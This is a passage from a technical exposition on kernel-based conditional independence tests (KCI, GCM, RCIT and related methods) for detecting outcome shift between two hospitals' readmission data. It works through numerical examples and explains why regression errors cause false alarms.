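Let X be a patient's number of earlier emergency visits and Y the length of the stay in days. This example uses linear kernels on Y and D, gives every pair of patients a weight of 1, and replaces the ridge regressions with ordinary straight-line fits. The fitted lines are 3x − 1 for Y and 0.2x − 0.2 for D.

| X | D | Y | Predicted Y | Residual of Y | Predicted D | Residual of D | Product |
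|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 3 | 5 | −2 | 0.2 | −0.2 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 1 | 11 | 8 | 3 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 1.8 |
| 4 | 0 | 8 | 11 | −3 | 0.6 | −0.6 | 1.8 |
| 5 | 1 | 14 | 14 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 6 | 1 | 18 | 17 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The products add up to 4, so their average, the residual covariance, is 0.667. With all weights equal to 1, the double sum is the square of the single sum, so T = 4²/6 = 2.67, which is n times the squared covariance. Most of T comes from the patients with three and four visits, where the hospitals overlap. The target patient there stayed three days longer than predicted, and the source patient stayed three days less than predicted.

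If each target stay is five days shorter, at 6, 9 and 13 days, the fitted line for the stay becomes 2x and the residuals become 1, −1, 0, 0, −1 and 1. The only non-zero products are 0.2 and −0.2, which cancel, so T = 0. The average stay is still 4.7 days longer at the target, but the number of earlier visits accounts for the whole difference.

If the weights come from a Gaussian kernel on X with bandwidth 1, T for the first dataset falls from 2.67 to 1.94. The drop is modest because the three non-zero products have the same sign and occur at neighbouring values of X.

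### What the ridge parameter does

The ridge parameter controls how closely the regressions follow the data. If it is too small, the regressions reproduce every observed value, R shrinks towards zero, and the residuals no longer contain evidence of a real shift. If it is too large, the regressions are too flat and leave part of the effect of X in both sets of residuals, so the residuals co-vary even without an outcome shift.

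Regression errors can make T large even when there is no outcome shift. In the second six-patient dataset, which has no outcome shift, a very large ridge penalty flattens both fitted lines to the overall averages and gives T = 8.17, three times the value that the real outcome shift produced. If the ridge only halves the two slopes, T is 0.51. If either slope is exactly right, T is 0 however wrong the other is, because the two regression errors are multiplied together. In theory, the test needs only one regression, but Pogodin and colleagues keep the second because it reduces the effect of errors in the first.

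Zhang and colleagues standardise every variable. They use ε = 0.001 when X has one or two features. With more features, they choose ε and the bandwidths by maximising the likelihood of a Gaussian process, a probabilistic form of the same regression. Pogodin and colleagues choose them by minimising leave-one-out error, the average error in predicting each record from all the others.

The kernel on D needs no tuning. Because D is either 0 or 1, a Gaussian kernel on it takes only two values, and after centring it is a multiple of the linear kernel. Changing the bandwidth therefore rescales T and the threshold by the same factor.

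### Setting the threshold

The permutation test for MMD shuffles D among all the records. For KCI, that would also break the link between X and D, so the shuffled data would have no covariate shift. KCI needs a threshold that allows P(X) to differ, and it approximates the null distribution in one of three ways.

All three start from the matrix M of terms in the double sum, so that T is the sum of the entries of M divided by n. If there is no outcome shift and the regressions are accurate, T behaves in large samples like

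(1/n) Σₖ λₖ Zₖ²,

where the λₖ are the eigenvalues of M and the Zₖ are independent standard normal variables. As with MMD, the distribution has a long right tail.

The Monte Carlo method of Zhang and colleagues computes the eigenvalues, draws the Zₖ many times, and counts how often the simulated sum exceeds T. For the six patients, M has one non-zero eigenvalue, 6.64, which is the sum of the squared products. The null distribution is therefore that of 1.107 Z², and its 5% threshold is 4.25. The observed value, 2.67, has a p-value of 0.12.

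The gamma approximation avoids the eigenvalues by fitting a gamma distribution with the same mean and variance, which are

mean = (1/n) · trace(M), variance = (2/n²) · trace(M²).

The gamma approximation is exact when there is one eigenvalue but not when there are many unequal ones, and researchers disagree about how much the error matters. Zhang and colleagues found that the approximation gave slightly too many false alarms, whereas He and colleagues consider it conservative. Pogodin and colleagues stopped using it because it gave incorrect p-values in their preliminary experiments.

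They use the wild bootstrap instead. It multiplies each patient's contribution by a random sign qᵢ, equal to 1 or −1, and recomputes

T* = (1/n) Σᵢ Σⱼ qᵢ qⱼ Mᵢⱼ.

The random signs remove any consistent direction from the products but keep their sizes. Three of the six patients have non-zero products, 0.4, 1.8 and 1.8. T* matches the observed T only when all three get the same sign, which happens in 2 of the 8 combinations, so the p-value is 0.25. A p-value below 0.05 would require at least six non-zero products. If the analyst draws the qᵢ from a normal distribution instead of using random signs, the wild bootstrap reproduces the Monte Carlo distribution exactly.

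The mathematical guarantees behind these thresholds depend on the regressions. He and colleagues found that the 2012 proof establishes the null distribution for the true conditional mean embeddings but has a gap when the embeddings are estimated, and the original researchers have acknowledged this gap. Pogodin and colleagues prove that if the analyst fits the regressions on separate data, and that dataset grows fast enough, the wild bootstrap keeps its level in the limit and its power against any fixed alternative approaches 1. Even under their most favourable smoothness condition, the regression dataset has to grow faster than the square of the number of test records.

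### The generalised covariance measure

The six-patient calculation is almost a test that Shah and Peters proposed, the generalised covariance measure (GCM). It takes the same products of residuals and divides their average by their standard deviation:

GCM = √n · (average product) / (standard deviation of the products)

When there is no outcome shift, this statistic is approximately standard normal in large samples, so the test rejects at the 5% level when the GCM is above 1.96 or below −1.96. For the six patients, the GCM is 2.01 and the p-value is 0.045. For the same products, the p-value was 0.12 with KCI's Monte Carlo threshold and 0.25 with random signs. The GCM uses the products' spread around their average, while KCI's null distribution uses their spread around zero. This difference shrinks in large samples when there is no outcome shift, but with six patients none of the large-sample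 p-values is trustworthy.

The GCM works with any regression method. For example, an analyst can predict the outcome with gradient-boosted trees and D with any classifier that outputs probabilities. Shah and Peters prove that, under mild conditions on the noise, the normal approximation holds if the product of the two mean squared errors shrinks faster than 1/n. This happens if each mean squared error shrinks faster than 1/√n, which is a slow rate for a regression.

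He et al. show that the GCM is nearly a special case of KCI, with linear kernels on Y and D and a constant weight on X. This simplification creates two blind spots. The first is an outcome shift whose direction varies with X. In the last row of the earlier table, readmissions rise among frequent visitors and fall among the others. The conditional covariances average to exactly zero, so the GCM can't detect the shift with any amount of data, whereas KCI is positive. He et al. construct a continuous version in which X is standard normal and the conditional covariance follows sin(X), so its sign varies with X. A GCM with a weight that varies with X can detect such shifts. KCI can too, through its kernel on X, if the kernel's bandwidth suits the shift. The choice of bandwidth also affects false alarms.

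The second blind spot is a change in P(Y|X) that leaves the conditional mean alone. If stays at the target become more variable but their average length given X does not change, the residuals of Y and D are uncorrelated. A Gaussian kernel on Y lets the test detect the shift because its features respond to spread as well as to the mean. Pogodin and colleagues simulated a similar dependence, with continuous variables and no domain label. The GCM almost never rejected, while KCI had high power. But part of that power was spurious, because KCI also rejected too often when there was no dependence. This blind spot doesn't exist for a yes-or-no outcome, because the mean determines the whole distribution.

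### What the test assumes

Like the MMD test, KCI can raise false alarms when records are not independent. Its theory also treats D as random.

Both hospitals must have patients across the range of X that matters. The conditional covariance contains the factor e(x)(1 − e(x)), which is 0.25 where the hospitals contribute equally and 0.0099 where only 1% of the patients come from the target. Because KCI depends on the square of the covariance, a shift confined to patients in the 1% group produces a KCI about 640 times smaller than an equal shift among the same number of patients in the evenly split group. A failure to reject is therefore evidence only about patients whom both hospitals treat in reasonable numbers.

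The distributions of Y and D must also change smoothly with X, because the regressions learn about each patient from patients with similar X. When X is continuous, every test needs some assumption of this kind, as the impossibility result on outcome shift showed. He and colleagues trace KCI's share of the difficulty entirely to the regressions. If an analyst knew the true conditional mean embeddings, a fixed threshold would keep the false alarm rate below 5% at every sample size. With kernels that never exceed 1, that threshold for KCI's unbiased estimate is about 32 · √(3/(n − 1)). KCI can't exceed 1, and the threshold drops below 1 only after about 3,070 records, so the threshold is useful as a theoretical argument but not as a practical test.

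### Cost and the randomised versions

An exact KCI test has to invert a matrix with one row and one column per record, and the Monte Carlo threshold also requires the eigenvalues of a second matrix of the same size, so computing time grows with the cube of the sample size. For the 13,983 records of the two-hospital readmission study, each matrix would have about 196 million entries, and the test would take about 340 times as long as with 2,000 records.

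Strobl, Visweswaran and Zhang (2017), in *Approximate Kernel-based Conditional Independence Tests for Fast Non-Parametric Causal Discovery*, replaced the matrices with random Fourier features, the random cosine waves that also speed up MMD. Their Randomized Conditional Independence Test (RCIT) works in four steps, given here for shift detection:

1. Compute 25 random features of X, 5 of the pair (Y,X) and 5 of D for every record.
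2. Regress the features of (Y,X) and of D on those of X by linear ridge regression, and keep the residuals.
3. Compute the 5 × 5 matrix of covariances between the two sets of residuals, add up the squares of its entries and multiply by n.
4. Compare the result with a weighted sum of squared normal variables, as in KCI, using a fast approximation to its distribution.

For a fixed number of features, the amount of computation grows in proportion to the number of records. On a laptop with 16 GB of memory, the exact test ran out of memory at 5,000 records, while RCIT processed a million in just over six seconds. With 500 to 2,000 records and a single conditioning variable, the tests had similar false alarm rates and power. With ten conditioning variables, the exact test's p-values were the least accurate.

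A second version, the Randomized conditional Correlation Test (RCoT), uses features of Y alone instead of (Y,X), which amounts to weighting all regions of X equally. Strobl and colleagues found it the best calibrated of the three tests when X has many variables. Like the GCM, however, it misses shifts that cancel out over X. They argue that exact cancellation requires a coincidence and is probably rare, but a shift that nearly cancels also loses most of its signal. A new discharge policy that helps one group of patients and harms another could easily produce a shift that nearly cancels. RCIT is the safer choice when opposite effects like these are plausible.

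Averin, Moysiadis and Katakis (2026), in *Conditional Independence Tests for Constraint-Based Causal Discovery*, note that standard implementations of kernel tests are mainly meant for continuous variables. This matters little for D, because any reasonable kernel on a yes-or-no variable gives the same test, but it is a problem if X includes categories such as diagnosis codes. Treating the codes as numbers would make codes 3 and 4 similar for no medical reason. Ramsey (2026), in *Fourier Feature Methods for Nonlinear Causal Discovery*, describes a variant of RCIT that avoids this by giving each category its own yes-or-no feature.

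### The original experiments

Zhang and colleagues first tested KCI on simulated data with 200 or 400 records and one to five conditioning variables, repeating each setting 1,000 times. With the Monte Carlo threshold, the false alarm rates were close to the intended 1% and 5%. KCI missed more dependences as they added conditioning variables, but its miss rate fell quickly when they doubled the sample. An earlier kernel test, which shuffles records within clusters of similar conditioning values, raised too many false alarms even with one conditioning variable and, with more than three, missed almost every dependence. Because KCI is more general than partial correlation, it missed far more dependences when the relations were linear and the noise Gaussian.

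They then used KCI inside the PC algorithm, which reconstructs a causal graph by running many conditional independence tests. On simulated four-variable graphs with 100 to 700 records, PC recovered the correct structure more often with KCI than with the earlier kernel test or partial correlation. On a dataset of Boston house prices, it found plausible links with KCI, such as one between the number of rooms and house value, but the true graph is unknown.

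All the simulated variables were continuous, and the conditioning variables were independent of one another. Hospital records have a yes-or-no D and dozens of correlated features, so the good false alarm rates in these simulations are weak evidence about shift detection. Later studies of KCI found many more false alarms.

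## Why conditional independence tests raise false alarms

KCI has trouble with false alarms partly because of a problem that any conditional independence test would face. When X is continuous, some distributions without an outcome shift produce data that no test could distinguish from data with an outcome shift. The rest of the trouble comes from errors in KCI's two regressions, which can look like an outcome shift.

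### The theorem of Shah and Peters

Let A and B be the variables tested for independence given X. For outcome shift, A is the outcome Y and B is the domain indicator D. Shah and Peters prove that if a test, at any sample size, keeps its false alarm rate at or below α for every continuous distribution in which A and B are independent given X, then it rejects with probability at most α under every continuous distribution in which they are dependent given X. Such a test detects dependence no better than rejecting at random with probability α. Only X needs to be continuous for the proof to hold, so the theorem also covers a binary D. The result of Lee and colleagues on outcome shift has the same form.

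He et al. illustrate the problem with one digit. X is a standard normal variable, A is the thirtieth decimal digit of X plus standard normal noise, and B is the same digit plus separate noise. The digit's variance is 8.25, so the correlation between A and B is 8.25/9.25, or 0.89, and X appears to have nothing to do with it. But X determines the digit, so once X is known to thirty decimal places, A carries no further information about B, and the two are independent given X. Computers usually store numbers to about 16 significant digits, so the data file would not contain the digit that explains the correlation. Any useful test would therefore wrongly reject conditional independence here.

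The proof turns every real dependence into a hidden one of this kind. Suppose that patients with the same blood pressure X return more often at the target hospital. Suppose we then change the twentieth decimal place of each blood pressure to an even digit if the patient returned and to an odd digit if not. No instrument could detect the change, but the altered X completely determines the outcome, so the hospital adds no information about it. The outcome shift has become a covariate shift in that digit. A test that detects the original shift in 80% of samples will also reject in about 80% of the altered samples, where every rejection is a false alarm. If the test's false alarm rate must stay below 5% on the altered data, its detection rate on the original data must also stay below about 5%.

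MMD avoids this problem because its permutation threshold is correct for any distribution, even one with structure hidden in distant decimal places. Such structure can make an MMD test miss a shift, but it cannot raise its false alarm rate. A permutation test for outcome shift would have to shuffle only records with the same X, and a continuous X rarely repeats, so few records could be shuffled.

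### Tests that are valid only in the limit

Shah and Peters's theorem concerns uniformly valid tests, whose false alarm rate stays below α for all distributions at once. Most practical tests are only pointwise valid, which means that their false alarm rate approaches α for each distribution separately, and the sample size this takes can differ between distributions. The ordinary t-test for a zero mean shows that a pointwise valid test can still be useful. No test of a zero mean can be both useful and uniformly valid over all distributions with finite variance, yet the t-test is pointwise valid and detects any fixed non-zero mean given enough data.

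Sutherland (2026) proved in *Conditional Independence Is Not (Quite) Pointwise Testable* that for any pointwise valid test of conditional independence at level α and any small ε, there is a conditionally dependent distribution against which the test's power is at most α + ε in the limit of infinite data. This holds even if the dependent distributions must have perfectly smooth densities. Nobody can therefore close the gap in Zhang and colleagues' proof for KCI without adding assumptions, because a complete proof would show that KCI is both pointwise valid and consistent against every dependence, which Sutherland's result rules out.

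The limit is less severe than the one for uniformly valid tests. Sutherland constructs a pointwise valid test from a measure Δ of conditional dependence, which is zero only under conditional independence, and a threshold δ that the analyst picks. Its power approaches

α + (1 − α) · min(1, Δ/δ).

At the 5% level, the test would reject 52.5% of the time when the dependence is half as strong as the threshold δ, and would eventually always reject when the dependence is stronger than δ. If δ shrinks as the data grow, the test is consistent against every dependence, but its false alarm rate climbs towards 100% for some distribution without dependence.

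The tests therefore need an assumption, and Sutherland lists three, any one of which is enough. X can be discrete, the distribution of one tested variable given X can be known, or the distribution of A and B can change slowly as X changes. Analysts of hospital records usually rely on the third, which is reasonable because a tiny difference in blood pressure should barely affect the chance of readmission. But even when this assumption is true, the analyst still doesn't know how much data the regressions need.

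### How regression errors become false alarms

He et al. consider the theorem a poor explanation of why KCI fails in practice, because dependence in real data is rarely hidden in the distant digits of a variable. They attribute the failures to ordinary regression error instead.

Write a(x) and b(x) for the true averages of A and B given X = x. The analyst fits both regressions on separate data and gets a(x) + Δ_A(x) and b(x) + Δ_B(x), where the Δ terms are errors. A new record then has the residuals A − a(X) − Δ_A(X) and B − b(X) − Δ_B(X). If A and B are independent given X, the true residuals A − a(X) and B − b(X) average zero and are uncorrelated at every x. When we multiply the two fitted residuals and average, only one term survives:

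E[ product of residuals | X = x ] = Δ_A(x) · Δ_B(x).

If we call this d(x), KCI estimates E[ k(X,X′) · d(X) · d(X′) ], where X and X′ are independent draws. This expectation is the squared length of the average of d(X)φ(X), so it can't be negative, and with a Gaussian kernel it is zero only if d is zero everywhere. Regression errors can therefore only push the average statistic up.

With the regressions held fixed, the estimate approaches this positive value as the test sample grows, while the threshold shrinks like 1/n because the methods that set it assume perfect regressions. The estimate eventually exceeds the threshold, so more test data bring more false alarms. Regression errors also make the statistic's fluctuations shrink more slowly, like 1/√n instead of 1/n, and the usual thresholds do not account for that either.

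Suppose, for example, that half of all patients are high-risk, and that at both hospitals 30% of high-risk patients and 10% of the others return. The target hospital supplies 70% of the high-risk records and 30% of the others, so there is a covariate shift but no outcome shift. Suppose also that the ridge penalty pulls both regressions halfway towards their overall averages. The fitted readmission rates are then 25% and 15%, and the fitted target shares are 60% and 40%. Both fits are too low for high-risk patients and too high for the rest, so d(x) is 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.005 for everyone. The table gives the false alarm rate of a nominal 5% test that weights all pairs of patients equally.

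| Test records | False alarm rate |
|---|---|
| 200 | 7% |
| 1,000 | 14% |
| 5,000 | 49% |
| 20,000 | 97% |

The errors in this example have matching signs because the same feature affects both readmission and the choice of hospital, and smoothing flattens both relationships in the same places. This is usual in shift detection, since analysts condition on X because it affects the outcome and differs between the datasets.

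He and colleagues compared overlapping and separate regression errors in a simulation with three conditioning variables, using 200 records for the regressions and 200 for the test. At a nominal level of 0.05, the false alarm rate was 0.21 when A and B depended on the same conditioning variable and 0.10 when they depended on different ones. The miss rates were 0 and 0.08, so the setting with more false alarms had fewer misses. This is expected if regression error raises the statistic whether or not A and B are conditionally independent. Each rate comes from 100 runs, and the false alarm rates have standard errors of 3 or 4 percentage points. The rate of 0.21 is therefore clearly too high, but the evidence that the rate is also inflated when A and B depend on different variables is weak.

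More regression data corrected the problem in a simpler setting with one conditioning variable and 200 test records. With 200 records for the regressions, the false alarm rate rose well above 5% for some bandwidths of the kernel on X. With 1,000, it stayed under control at every bandwidth tested. An analyst with plenty of data can therefore reduce false alarms by using most of the records for the regressions and testing on the rest, though the test loses some power. The regressions may need a very large share. Pogodin and colleagues note that even in the best case, the error of a conditional mean embedding shrinks only with the fourth root of the number of records, so halving it takes 16 times as much data.

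He et al. also reran a published analysis of face photographs, which tested whether a region of the face helps predict a person's age once the rest of the face is known. The original study used a neural network pretrained on ImageNet and found p-values above 5% for the masked regions, which suggested that no single region was essential. When they trained the same network from random starting weights instead, its age predictions became less accurate and the p-values fell for every region. A researcher using the weaker network would have been more inclined to conclude that each region matters, although the photographs were the same.

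### Choosing the kernel on X

The kernel on X determines which patients' residual products the statistic adds together. Many implementations reuse the kernel from one of the regressions, but a bandwidth that works well for predicting an outcome may not work well for detecting a shift. He and colleagues give the example of two machine parts whose behaviour follows slow trends in vibration, but which affect each other only through high-frequency resonance. Here the regressions need a wide bandwidth and the test needs a narrow one.

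They work out exactly their example of a dependence whose sign varies with X. A and B are each a function of a standard normal X plus standard normal noise, and the two noise terms have correlation sin(βX) given X. With linear kernels on A and B, perfect regressions and a Gaussian kernel of bandwidth σ on X, the population value of KCI is

KCI = ½ · e^(−β²) · √(σ²/(σ² + 2)) · (e^(2β²/(σ² + 2)) − 1).

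The table gives the value of this formula for slow and fast changes of sign. The last column gives the standard deviation of the estimate with 200 records when A and B are independent given X.

| Squared bandwidth σ² | KCI, sin(X) | KCI, sin(3X) | Noise without dependence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.031 | 0.046 | 0.0019 |
| 2 | 0.084 | 0.004 | 0.0054 |
| 200 | 0.002 | 0.000006 | 0.0071 |

At σ² = 200, the kernel gives nearly all pairs of records similar weights, so positive and negative products cancel and the signal is too small to distinguish from the noise. The generalised covariance measure corresponds to an infinite bandwidth. At σ² = 0.02, most pairs get a weight close to zero, so KCI is smaller than at σ² = 2, but so is the noise. For sin(X), the signal is about 16 times the noise at both of these bandwidths. A much narrower kernel would eventually fail because too few pairs would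 contribute. For sin(3X), the kernel at σ² = 2 smooths over the changes of sign, and the signal falls below the noise.

No single bandwidth suits every shift, so He and colleagues choose the bandwidth that maximises the ratio of the estimated KCI to its standard deviation on the training data, as Liu and colleagues do for MMD. In a simulation with sin(3X), the generalised covariance measure failed to detect the dependence. KCI often missed it with an untuned kernel but had a low miss rate with a tuned one.

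MMD's permutation test keeps its level for any kernel tuned on separate data, but KCI does not have this guarantee. If there is no dependence but the regressions are imperfect, the only systematic signal in the residuals is d(x), the product of the two regression errors. Maximising the ratio then selects the bandwidth at which these errors look most like a shift. In the simulations with 200 training records, tuning favoured the bandwidths with the most false alarms. Testing on fresh records does not help, because their residuals are computed from the same two fitted regressions and contain the same errors.

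Tuning the kernel on X slightly lowered the false alarm rate when A, B and their dependence all involved the same one of three conditioning variables, probably because the tuned kernel ignored the two irrelevant variables. Tuning raised the rate when they involved different variables and the regressions had little training. An analyst who tunes the kernel therefore needs better regressions than one who fixes it in advance.

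### Known conditional distributions

In the Model-X setting, the analyst knows the exact distribution of one tested variable given X and doesn't need to estimate it. For outcome shift, this means knowing e(x), the probability that a record with features x comes from the target. The analyst can use these probabilities to draw a new value of D, the source-or-target label, for every record, recompute the statistic, and repeat many times. If there is no outcome shift, the real D is one more draw from the same distribution, so ranking the real statistic among the simulated ones gives an exact p-value, as in a permutation test.

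The assumption holds when someone controlled D. A company that assigns users at random to two versions of a product knows e(x), and so does an auditor who sends the same prompts to two language models. Nobody assigned patients to the two hospitals at random, so the analyst has to estimate e(x), and the guarantee becomes approximate. He and Sutherland (2026) warn in *Sequential Kernel-based Conditional Independence Testing via Adaptive Betting* that a powerful enough test will then detect the mismatch between the simulated and real values and reject even when there is no conditional dependence.

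### Spending more data on one regression

Since d(x) is the product of two errors, one accurate regression is enough to make it small. Pogodin and colleagues therefore recommend giving one regression the most data and accepting a rougher fit for the other, if necessary by using a simpler class of functions that needs less data.

For outcome shift, the regression of D on X is the natural one to improve, because it does not use outcomes. A hospital usually has far more records than confirmed outcomes, and it can use all of them to estimate e(x) if the extra records come from the same two populations in the same proportions. In the invented example, suppose extra records cut the error in the target shares from 10 percentage points to 1, while the readmission regression stays as poor as before. The false alarm rate with 20,000 test records then falls from 97% to 7%.

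Pogodin and colleagues' test, SplitKCI, also reduces the effect of errors in the rougher regression. The statistic multiplies residuals from pairs of records, so an error in one fitted curve is multiplied by itself. SplitKCI fits that regression twice, on separate halves of the training data, and uses one fit for each record in a pair. The random parts of the two errors are then independent and tend to cancel. The part caused by the ridge penalty remains, because the penalty smooths both fits in the same direction. Each fit also has only half the data. The theoretical upper bound on the bias is far lower for SplitKCI than for KCI, but Pogodin and colleagues say that the constants in these bounds are unlikely to be realistic. Several of the same researchers, in a paper with He and others, judge that SplitKCI lowers the false alarm rate but is "far from solving the issue".

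### Replacing ridge regression

Tuning the bandwidths and ridge parameter of KCI's regressions is slow on large datasets. *The Generalised Kernel Covariance Measure* (Bergen, Sejdinovic and Didelez, 2026) lets the analyst use any regression method that can predict kernel features. Its main example is a random forest, which consists of many decision trees that each sort patients into small groups. The forest predicts a patient's kernel features as a weighted average of those of the training patients who land in the same groups.

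Bergen and colleagues give a guarantee stronger than pointwise validity. The false alarm rate approaches the chosen level uniformly over any set of distributions for which the two regression errors meet the same condition as in the generalised covariance measure, along with some milder conditions. These errors are measured on the training records, so the regressions need not extrapolate. Controlling false alarms is still difficult because it depends on how well the regressions perform, and Bergen and colleagues leave open which families of distributions meet the condition.

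One simulation study used seven conditioning variables and 500 to 2,000 records. In three settings where the tested variables were conditionally independent, a test using random forests had false alarm rates close to 5% at every sample size, while each of the other tests, including KCI, had inflated rates in several cases. In a fourth such setting, both tested variables followed the same fast wave, sin(2πX₁), where X₁ is one of the conditioning variables. Most of the other tests consistently raised false alarms even with 2,000 records, while the forest test's rate approached 5% as the sample grew. The ridge regressions used a default bandwidth and a fixed ridge parameter, so a carefully tuned KCI might have done better.

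Bergen and colleagues weight all regions of X equally, because a kernel on X can raise the false alarm rate in finite samples. Like the generalised covariance measure, their test therefore misses shifts that cancel out over X, but its Gaussian kernels on A and B still let it detect changes in spread.

### Testing as records arrive

When a monitoring system runs a test on every new batch, regression errors have many chances to cause a false alarm. He and Sutherland combine KCI with the betting approach, in which a gambler bets against the null hypothesis and the analyst rejects it when the gambler's wealth reaches 20. Earlier betting tests of conditional independence assume that the analyst knows the exact distribution of one variable given X. He and Sutherland's test instead re-estimates both regressions from past data before each new batch of 20 records.

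For each batch, the test measures how well the residual products of the new records match those of the earlier records, then divides the result by the same measure computed among the earlier records alone. The resulting payoff is close to 1 when there is a dependence, strong or weak, and close to 0 when there is none. The test cuts the payoff off at −1 so that the gambler can never lose more than the stake. Before doing so, it subtracts a small amount to offset the advantage that the cut-off gives the gambler. He and Sutherland estimate this amount with a normal approximation, so the game is only approximately fair.

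They bound the remaining unfairness. If the gambler's average gain on batch t without any dependence is at most Uₜ and the stake is λₜ, the false alarm rate over T batches is at most

α · exp(λ₁U₁ + … + λ_T U_T).

One part of Uₜ is proportional to the product of the two regression errors, and the other parts come from the normal approximation. With a 10% stake and a gain of at most 0.02 per batch, the upper limit on the probability of a false alarm rises from 5% to 6.1% after 100 batches and 37% after 1,000. Uₜ shrinks as more data improve the regressions, but the method has no fixed limit on this probability for a monitor that runs forever.

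In experiments where the regressions had to be learned as the data arrived, the new test usually kept its false alarms low, while competing betting tests often did not. One task used computer-generated images to test whether a full image gives more information about an object's shape than a cropped view. When the crop contained the whole object, the full image added no information about shape, but the competing tests' rejection rates quickly approached 100%. The new test's rate stayed much lower. Another task used car insurance prices in four US states to test whether premiums depend on a neighbourhood's minority status once the driver's risk is known. To measure false alarms, He and Sutherland shuffled premiums among drivers with similar risk factors, and the new test rarely rejected. This check assumes that drivers in the same group are comparable, which is again an assumption of smoothness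 in X.

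## Testing for outcome shift with MMD and KCI

The two-hospital readmission study by Singh and colleagues introduces SHIFT (Subgroup-scanning Hierarchical Inference Framework for performance drifT), a method that looks for groups of people for whom a model has got worse. To judge its power, they compared it with KCI, which can test for outcome shift directly, and MMD, which they had to adapt for the purpose.

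### From a joint test to a conditional one

Both tests use the model's loss ℓ in place of the outcome Y. KCI tests whether ℓ is independent of D given X. MMD compares the pairs (ℓ,X) in the two datasets, so it tests whether (ℓ,X) is independent of D. The joint distribution of the three variables factorises as

P(ℓ,X,D) = P(D) · P(X|D) · P(ℓ|X,D).

The pair (ℓ,X) is independent of D exactly when, for every x and every value of ℓ,

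P(x|D=0) · P(ℓ|x,D=0) = P(x|D=1) · P(ℓ|x,D=1).

If P(X) is the same in both datasets, the first factor on each side cancels wherever x occurs, leaving P(ℓ|x,D=0) = P(ℓ|x,D=1), which is KCI's null hypothesis. If P(X) has changed, the full equation can't hold everywhere, because summing both sides over ℓ gives P(x|D=0) = P(x|D=1). MMD's null hypothesis is therefore false under every covariate shift, even if the distribution of the loss given X is unchanged.

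Singh and colleagues rely on this equivalence only in a simulation where they kept P(X) fixed. The auditors of language-model hosts also controlled P(X) because they chose the prompts, but an analyst comparing two hospitals usually can't.

The joint test can mislead badly, as an example with one binary feature X shows. Suppose half of the source records have X = 1, and the model is wrong on 10% of records with X = 0 and 30% of those with X = 1. With a kernel that equals 1 when two (ℓ, X) pairs are identical and 0 otherwise, MMD² is the sum of the squared differences between the source and target probabilities of the four (ℓ, X) cells.

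| Cell | Source | P(X=1) rises to 0.9 | Error rate at X=1 rises to 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| X=0, correct | 0.45 | 0.09 | 0.45 |
| X=0, wrong | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| X=1, correct | 0.35 | 0.63 | 0.25 |
| X=1, wrong | 0.15 | 0.27 | 0.25 |
| Average loss | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.30 |
| MMD² from the source | – | 0.224 | 0.02 |
| KCI | – | 0 | 0.0006 |

The covariate shift in the third column produces an MMD² eleven times that of the outcome shift in the fourth, although it raises the average loss by less. An analyst who used MMD² to measure outcome shift would rank the two cases in the wrong order. KCI, computed here with equal numbers of records from each dataset, is zero for the covariate shift and positive for the outcome shift.

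A monitor that tracks only the average loss has the same defect, because the loss rises from 0.20 to 0.28 in the third column even though the relation between X and Y does not change. *What Changed?* (2026) reports that such drift detectors raise false alarms for a change in P(Y|X) on streams where only P(X) changes.

### Testing the loss instead of the outcome

Computing the loss requires the true outcomes in the target data, so neither test can run until they arrive. Testing X alone is not a substitute, because it can miss outcome shift. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026) changed P(Y|X) in ten tabular datasets while keeping P(X) the same. On nine of the ten, a monitor without labels could not distinguish these changes from chance variation, although the model's accuracy fell by 52 to 98 percentage points.

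When the outcome Y is 0 or 1 and ℓ is the 0-1 loss (1 for a wrong prediction, 0 for a correct one), ℓ is independent of D given X exactly when Y is. Replacing Y with ℓ therefore does not change the null hypothesis. The model's prediction f(x) depends only on x, and ℓ equals Y where the model predicts 0 and 1 − Y where it predicts 1, so given X, each variable determines the other.

Testing the loss and testing Y involve the same hypotheses, but the loss can be harder to regress on X. Suppose a hospital flags patients whose predicted risk exceeds 20%, and the predictions are accurate. The expected loss is 0.2 just below the threshold and 0.8 just above it. Ridge regression with a Gaussian kernel will smooth over this jump, but the readmission rate itself changes gradually. Regression errors are the main source of KCI's false alarms, so an analyst with a yes-or-no outcome may do better to test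 Y than the loss.

With three or more classes, tests on the loss miss some outcome shifts. Suppose a model predicts where patients go after discharge, and of those predicted to go home, 70% do, 20% go to a rehabilitation clinic and 10% go to a nursing home. If the last two figures swap, P(Y|X) has changed and the hospital may need more nursing-home places, but the model is still wrong for 30% of these patients. The distribution of ℓ given X is the same, so no test on the loss can detect the change, however much data is available. Squared error can also hide shifts in numerical outcomes, because if the model predicts a stay of five days, stays of three and seven days give the same loss.

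Testing the loss has an advantage when the analyst cares only about the model's performance, because it ignores changes that don't affect performance. But the loss has to be tested given X, because changes in different groups can cancel out in the average. Suppose a model predicts that nobody will be readmitted, and two equally large groups of patients have readmission rates of 30% and 40%. If the rates change to 60% and 10%, the average error stays at 35%, but a model that now predicted readmission for the first group would have an error of only 25%. *Concept Drift Monitoring and Diagnostics of Supervised Learning Models via Score Vectors* (2020) describes this situation, in which the error rate stays the same but updating the model would lower it. KCI on the loss given X can detect the change because the error doubles in one group and falls by three quarters in the other.

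The converse also happens. In the fourth column of the table, the error rate at X = 1 rises from 0.3 to 0.5, and no prediction based on X can lower it. *On the Change of Decision Boundaries and Loss in Learning* (2022) distinguishes a change in P(Y|X) from a change in the best available model, and proves that the two coincide only under conditions on the model class and the loss function. An outcome shift detected in the loss is therefore a reason to investigate, but retraining may not help.

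### Shifts that affect only a subgroup

Suppose the outcome shift affects only a subgroup A, which makes up a share s of both datasets, and everything else stays the same. The unaffected records cancel when we subtract one mean embedding from the other, so the shift is diluted just as when a language-model host replaces only a fraction of its answers:

MMD² = s² · MMD²(A),

where MMD²(A) compares only the records in the subgroup. KCI shrinks in the same way. It averages over pairs of records, and only pairs with both members in the subgroup contribute, which is a share s² of them.

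The table applies this to a subgroup whose error rate rises from 0.3 to 0.5, using the same indicator kernel. The last column assumes the noise in the statistic doesn't depend on s, which is roughly true.

| Share affected | Rise in average loss | MMD² | Records needed, relative to a shift that affects everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.200 | 0.0800 | 1 |
| 50% | 0.100 | 0.0200 | 4 |
| 25% | 0.050 | 0.0050 | 16 |
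| 7.8% | 0.016 | 0.0005 | 164 |

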